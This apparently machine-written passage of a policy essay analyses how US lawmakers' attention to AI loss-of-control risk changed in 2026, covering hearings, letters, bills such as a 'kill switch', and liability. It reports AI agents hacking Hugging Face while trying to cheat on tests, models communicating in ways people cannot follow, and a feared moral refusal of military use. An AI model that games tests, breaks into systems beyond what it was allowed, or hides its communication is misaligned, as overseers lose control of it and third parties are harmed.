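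Three months earlier, on 16 April, two subcommittees of the House Oversight Committee had held an informal roundtable on AI and American power. *Burlison and Timmons Announce Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence Influencing American Prosperity* (2026), from Rep. Eric Burlison's office, listed growth, productivity, industrial competitiveness and defense as the subjects. Burlison, a Missouri Republican, opened with the race against China. He said that every gap in American leadership was a weakness for adversaries to exploit (House Oversight Committee, *Burlison Opens Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence and American Prosperity*, 2026).

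The seven guests included a lobbyist for manufacturers and executives from the tractor maker John Deere and a manufacturing start-up. Robert Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, treated fear of job loss as an obstacle to adopting AI. In ITIF's *Comments to House Oversight Regarding AI and American Power* (2026), he warned that a Chinese victory would give China economic leverage over the United States and probably better weapons.

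The members' worries were more varied than the agenda. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Dave Min's office, describes questions about AI's energy use, fake pornographic images, and federal workers who put sensitive data into chatbots. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, feared that a model might refuse on moral grounds to let the American military use lethal force. That is technically a loss-of-control risk too, because the system would be acting against its users' wishes. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether the AI race might mean "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Atkinson did not think AI would kill people, but he wanted serious federal funding for safety research.

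On 30 September, Josh Hawley chaired a Senate hearing called "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) presents the Hugging Face incident as the hearing's central example. Chris Painter, the president of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, said about 700 agents had taken part in the break-in and described it as an offshoot of a larger effort to cheat on tests. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a group that studies AI deception, called the recent incidents "our warning shots".

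Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked Hobbhahn how soon AI systems might communicate in a form that people could not follow. Hobbhahn answered, "Minus 12 months," meaning researchers had already seen it. Andy Kim of New Jersey, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried that companies might never report many incidents.

Comparing the April and September sessions overstates the effect of the Hugging Face incident. Loss of control was one worry among many in April and the subject of the whole session in September, but Hawley had chosen that subject, so a count of risk passages would partly measure his choice of title. One session was in the House and the other in the Senate, so no member took part in both. The April session also followed a recent event, Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview, which many of the members were anxious about. Crane had asked about Chinese and Russian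 misinformation the previous September, and his later question about destruction still came before the Hugging Face incident, so something else must have prompted it.

### Two letters and a series of bills

Letters from members of Congress are somewhat fairer to compare than the two sessions, because members choose what to put in them. When 35 House members wrote to the National Cyber Director in May, none of the emergencies they listed involved a model acting against its own developer. On 10 August, 19 House Democrats (Casar, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026) began their case for hearings with that kind of emergency. They described the hacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's test models as a possible "canary in the coal mine", then turned to job loss.

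One of the signers was Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, who in April had talked about energy, the climate and the use of AI in the war with Iran. Signing a colleague's letter is weaker evidence than raising a subject oneself, but she is one of the few members whose public concerns can be compared before and after July. The May and August signers also differed, since more than half of the May signers were Republicans. The August letter contained no comparison between AI and an earlier technology, so loss of control could move to the top of a list of concerns without such a comparison.

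Bills followed quickly too.

| Date in 2026 | Sponsors | Main proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July | Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | Let the Department of Homeland Security order a dangerous model shut down |
| 3 September | Josh Gottheimer (Democrat) and Mike Lawler (Republican) | Write federal standards for identifying AI agents and logging their actions |
| 23 September | Bernie Sanders (independent), with Greg Casar (Democrat) | Ban superintelligence permanently |
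| 1 October | Josh Hawley (Republican) and Chris Murphy (Democrat) | Make developers and operators liable when their agents hack |

*House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026) places the first bill only days after OpenAI's disclosure. The bill set a threshold of $100 million in computing costs and fines of up to $20 million a day for ignoring a shutdown order. Few offices could draft something that detailed in a few days, and Moran had asked about self-improving AI at a hearing a year earlier. The incident probably affected when he and Lieu introduced the bill more than what they believed. In August, Lieu said that Congress had to pass the bill that year because models were already hacking other companies (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

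Sanders also took powerful AI seriously before the incident. When he announced his bill, he cited the Hugging Face attack and argued that companies should not be allowed to make their products more advanced if they were losing control of them. Axios calls him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence. Barrett (2026) reports in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that the bill would also create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence.

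Gottheimer drew a much narrower lesson. In Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026), he says nobody can see agents on a network or verify who built them, and calls this a "five-alarm security risk." His bill would have federal experts write standards that most organizations could ignore, including standards for keeping an inventory of agents. An inventory would help a company notice a stray agent but would do little about a model that hides its aims during a developer's tests.

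An event can narrow attention much as a comparison can. The break-in was a cyberattack, so several of the proposals treat loss of control as a kind of hacking. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Hawley told the September hearing he was unsure AI would cause human extinction but was deeply concerned about cyberattacks by agents. His concern was reasonable because attacks had happened, but the next failure might not involve hacking.

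### Too many events at once

Other events besides the incident also caused alarm that summer and fall. By 10 August, Anthropic had disclosed three incidents of its own. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that the race to build self-improving models might end in human extinction. Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, the Senate majority leader, were then negotiating a safety bill. People familiar with the talks attributed the bill largely to Coxon's resignation, according to LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

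Solender likewise links several bipartisan efforts to warnings that current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI gave that month. Kapko (2026), in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, reports that Hawley used such warnings to strengthen his inquiry into the break-in. Sanders announced his bill the same day OpenAI released a new model, Astra, which the company's president said might qualify as artificial general intelligence.

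The earliest responses are the best evidence for the effect of the hacking incidents, because Lieu and Moran's bill and Casar's letter both came before Coxon's resignation. It is impossible to say how much of the attention by late September came from the Hugging Face hack, other hacks, employees' warnings or the new model.

This matters less for deciding whether events or comparisons better explain legislators' attention. Hacks and new models are evidence about AI, and a warning from someone who builds AI is at least informed opinion. Whichever mattered most, legislators were responding to information about AI rather than the memory of an earlier technology.

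Concern also seemed to be growing before 2026. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), which opposed Hawley's bills, observed that more and more Republicans were echoing Democrats' warnings about AI. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had already named loss of control in their evaluation bill. Some of the increase after July might have happened anyway, though probably more slowly.

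### Party and voters

At the September hearing, senators' party predicted the remedies they wanted better than the risks they noticed. Roll Call reports that Democrats concentrated on mandatory safety standards, while most Republicans stayed closer to President Trump's position, especially on competing with China. Chamber of Progress likewise found that Republicans were far more likely to raise China in 2023. But Hawley, a Republican, had called the hearing to make companies answer for rogue agents, and Ashley Moody, a Florida Republican, asked about AI incident reporting, fraud and harm to children.

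Ideology alone does not easily explain why senators and representatives from both parties took up loss of control after July. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach* (2026) describes separate inquiries that showed growing concern about AI eluding human control. Party leaders had more influence over what happened next. Solender reports that Speaker Mike Johnson signaled the House would not act before its election recess, while Trump dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as a hoax. He also predicted that AI and data centers would drive more economic growth than oil, gold, diamonds "or even the Internet".

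Voters' concerns explain legislators' general interest in AI better than their interest in loss of control. Atkinson told the April roundtable that two-thirds of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. If members followed voters, labor risk would have been their main concern in the fall. Instead, Casar and his colleagues put it second, and the reports of Hawley's hearing mention it mainly because Blumenthal promoted a bill that covers harm to labor markets. Most of the people in Engagious's August focus groups had not heard of the Hugging Face incident, so pressure from voters probably did not cause the first bills about it.

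Elections could still have affected how much time members gave to AI as a whole. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, said that AI was consistently a top issue for voters in his district, and often the top one. In a Quinnipiac poll discussed in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), 91 percent of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI. Someone who wants guardrails may be thinking of jobs, children or chatbots, so a member can answer that demand with almost any AI bill.

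### Committees and witnesses

Committee jurisdiction is a serious rival explanation for the difference between the April and September sessions, because one was about economic power and the other about homeland security. A House Homeland Security subcommittee hearing in early June is a closer match for September. The committee's own account, *AI, Cybersecurity Leaders Stress the Need for US Leadership* (2026), presents the hearing as about protecting infrastructure and keeping America's lead. According to Tech Policy Press' *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*, the chair did mention software that "plans and acts on its own", but described it as a new attack surface, or another way for attackers to get in.

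By September, the senators were asking who should pay when an agent attacks somebody without being told to. Both committees dealt with homeland security and both hearings covered AI and hacking, but the discussion had moved from misuse toward loss of control. That change supports the explanation that events shape which risks legislators attend to. The comparison is imperfect because the hearings took place in different chambers under different chairs.

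Hawley's record is another reason not to put too much weight on jurisdiction. The subcommittee he chaired in September covers disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census, so an AI company was not an obvious subject for it to investigate. A chair with a strong interest in a subject can evidently pursue it even when it falls outside the subcommittee's usual work.

Committee jurisdiction may matter more for whether the attention lasts. Foster and Lieu want a select committee on AI in the House, but LaCasse notes that it may be hard to win over Democrats whose committees already oversee AI. The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* argues for a committee of both chambers to address the danger of AI systems automating AI research. If Baumgartner and Jones are right about venues, such a committee would keep asking about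 loss of control after other members had turned to other issues.

The choice of witnesses could also explain the change between April and September. People from companies that build frontier models testified at the 2023 hearings, where Leach found senators adopting the industry's ideas, but none of the five September witnesses worked for such a company. Besides Painter and Hobbhahn, Hawley's subcommittee heard from Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI partly because he no longer trusted it to act responsibly. Senators who heard these three testify would naturally ask about AI that deceives people.

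But the incident helped determine who was worth inviting. METR had investigated it, so Painter had information that nobody could have offered in April. His presence was therefore partly an effect of the incident, rather than a separate cause of the senators' attention. Crane's question in April also shows that members can raise a risk their guests did not come to discuss.

The industry was not trying to keep safety off the agenda in September. OpenAI was lobbying Congress for mandatory national safety requirements, and a spokesperson told Roll Call that the company had met with members dozens of times in recent weeks. Sam Altman declined Hawley's invitation to testify, which the company said had arrived only on the Friday before the hearing. Hawley accused AI executives of wanting regulation "except that they want to write all the regulations". On this evidence, companies had more reason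 to influence the details of a law than to hide the risk.

### Hawley's product comparison

Comparisons continued after July. At the September hearing, Hawley said of AI agents, "At the end of the day, they're a product." His position, which Liu quotes in its simpler form as "if you break it, you pay for it", was that an agent's makers should be responsible if they made it recklessly and it crashed a hospital's emergency room or shut down a bank.

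Hawley had used the same comparison a year earlier for a different risk. In September 2025, he and Richard Durbin introduced a bill that would classify AI systems as products. JD Supra's *Emerging Legal Challenges* traces the bill to testimony that month about chatbots that had harmed children. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*, Hawley pointed out that parents can sue the maker of a defective toy car that injures a child, and asked why AI should be different.

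The risk changed from a chatbot harming a child's mental health in 2025 to a break-in by an agent in 2026, but the comparison stayed the same, so it cannot explain the change. New cases can explain it, although Hawley's interest in suing technology companies goes back at least to 2023.

The comparison was more clearly linked to the remedy. The 2025 bill would let people sue developers over defective design, failure to warn and broken promises about a product, according to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). State attorneys general could also sue, according to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*. Such lawsuits work best when an identifiable person suffers a provable injury from an identifiable defect. The comparison therefore suits a chatbot that encourages self-harm or an agent that disables a hospital.

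The comparison with product liability gives legislators little reason to think about jobs. An AI system that replaces an accountant may be working as its maker advertised, so there is no defect to sue over. False political content is also a poor fit, because the harm may consist of many small effects on people who never learn they were deceived.

Even the Hugging Face incident does not fit American product liability law well. That law generally applies to companies that sell or distribute a product, and OpenAI's agents were still being tested. Courts often let bystanders such as Hugging Face sue over a defective product, but if the product had not been sold, the claim would probably be for ordinary negligence or unlawful access to computers. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which sued OpenAI the day before the hearing, relied on California's computer-access law.

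Hawley and Murphy's bill also goes beyond product liability. The Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) explains that the bill would amend the main federal law against hacking. A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it failed to take reasonable precautions and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. Murphy said executives might go to prison. Sellers of faulty toys do not usually face that threat, so the bill draws as much on the idea that an agent is like a burglar's accomplice as on the idea that it is a product.

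Paul Ohm, a Georgetown University law professor, told the senators that existing hacking laws might fail because many require proof of human intent, and an agent may break in without anyone intending it. He recommended strict liability for serious physical injuries and deaths, so that a company would have to pay even if it had been careful. He thought negligence and product liability claims could already cover some cases, but expected years of confusing litigation without a clearer law.

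By October, people who wanted fewer rules had also embraced liability. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that the White House preferred lawsuits to new regulation, but that experts doubted American law covered rogue agents. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects conflict over who pays. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed making it easier for third parties to sue developers. An emphasis on liability could thus support either a new statute or an argument against advance regulation.

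Other remedies for agents do not depend on finding a defect. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes lawsuits (the stick), immunity from some lawsuits (the carrot) for companies that accept outside audits and disclose more, and a fund (the net) that pays victims quickly without deciding who was at fault. A legislator who thinks only of a faulty toy is likely to overlook the immunity and the fund.

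### Product safety in the EU AI Act

European legislators had used the product comparison earlier and differently. Hawley focused mainly on product liability, which compensates people after an injury. The European Commission based its 2021 proposal for the AI Act on product safety rules, which are meant to prevent injuries. Under the European rules for toys, machinery and medical devices, a manufacturer has to show that a product meets certain requirements before marking it with the letters CE and selling it.

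The AI Act applies this method to "high-risk" systems, including AI in medical devices and software that ranks job applicants. Developers must manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. A system's intended purpose largely determines which rules apply. That works for software that ranks applicants but not for a general-purpose model. The 2021 proposal set no specific duties for such models.

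European legislators had started to discuss this gap before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but ChatGPT's success made the gap much harder to ignore. The final law of 2024 includes separate duties for general-purpose models. Developers of the most powerful ones must assess and reduce serious risks, including problems of human control, and report serious incidents. In Europe, too, legislators kept the product comparison while a new technology changed which risks they noticed.

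The Act leaves some gaps. It generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, which is when the Hugging Face incident happened. It regulates AI that employers use to hire or dismiss people but does not address employers replacing staff with AI. A European directive on product liability, also from 2024, treats software as a product. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so it is too new to show whether the threat of lawsuits makes AI developers more careful.

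### The race with China continues

The September senators also kept talking about a race with China. "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause," said Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, said policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place" because safeguards might slow American companies but not Chinese ones. Burlison had cited the race in April as a reason to build AI faster. By September, agents had already escaped, and concern about the race did not keep senators from discussing loss of control, but they still cited it as a reason not to slow down.

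Gallego used his own comparison with earlier technologies to challenge this argument's assumption that Beijing would accept any risk to win. China had severely restricted the internet and social media, he said, so it was hard to believe that its government would let rogue agents "go crazy" in an economy it controlled so closely. His point weakens the case against American safeguards but doesn't refute it, because China might restrict agents at home and still build more powerful models.

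METR was allowed to investigate only one of several incidents and had six days on OpenAI's premises. Kokotajlo (2026), *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, borrows from a film to describe this, likening it to visiting Jurassic Park to investigate a worker's death without being able to ask about the other dinosaur escapes. The comparison made his demand for more disclosure memorable, but the evidence for the demand was the limits on METR's investigation, which he could have described without the comparison.

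Attention to an incident does not necessarily produce support for new laws. On 2 December, a House Oversight subcommittee held a hearing on policy options after the rise in cyber incidents. Burlison, who had opened the April roundtable by raising the race against China, took part. White reports in *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents* that members suggested existing law might already give the government adequate means of enforcement.
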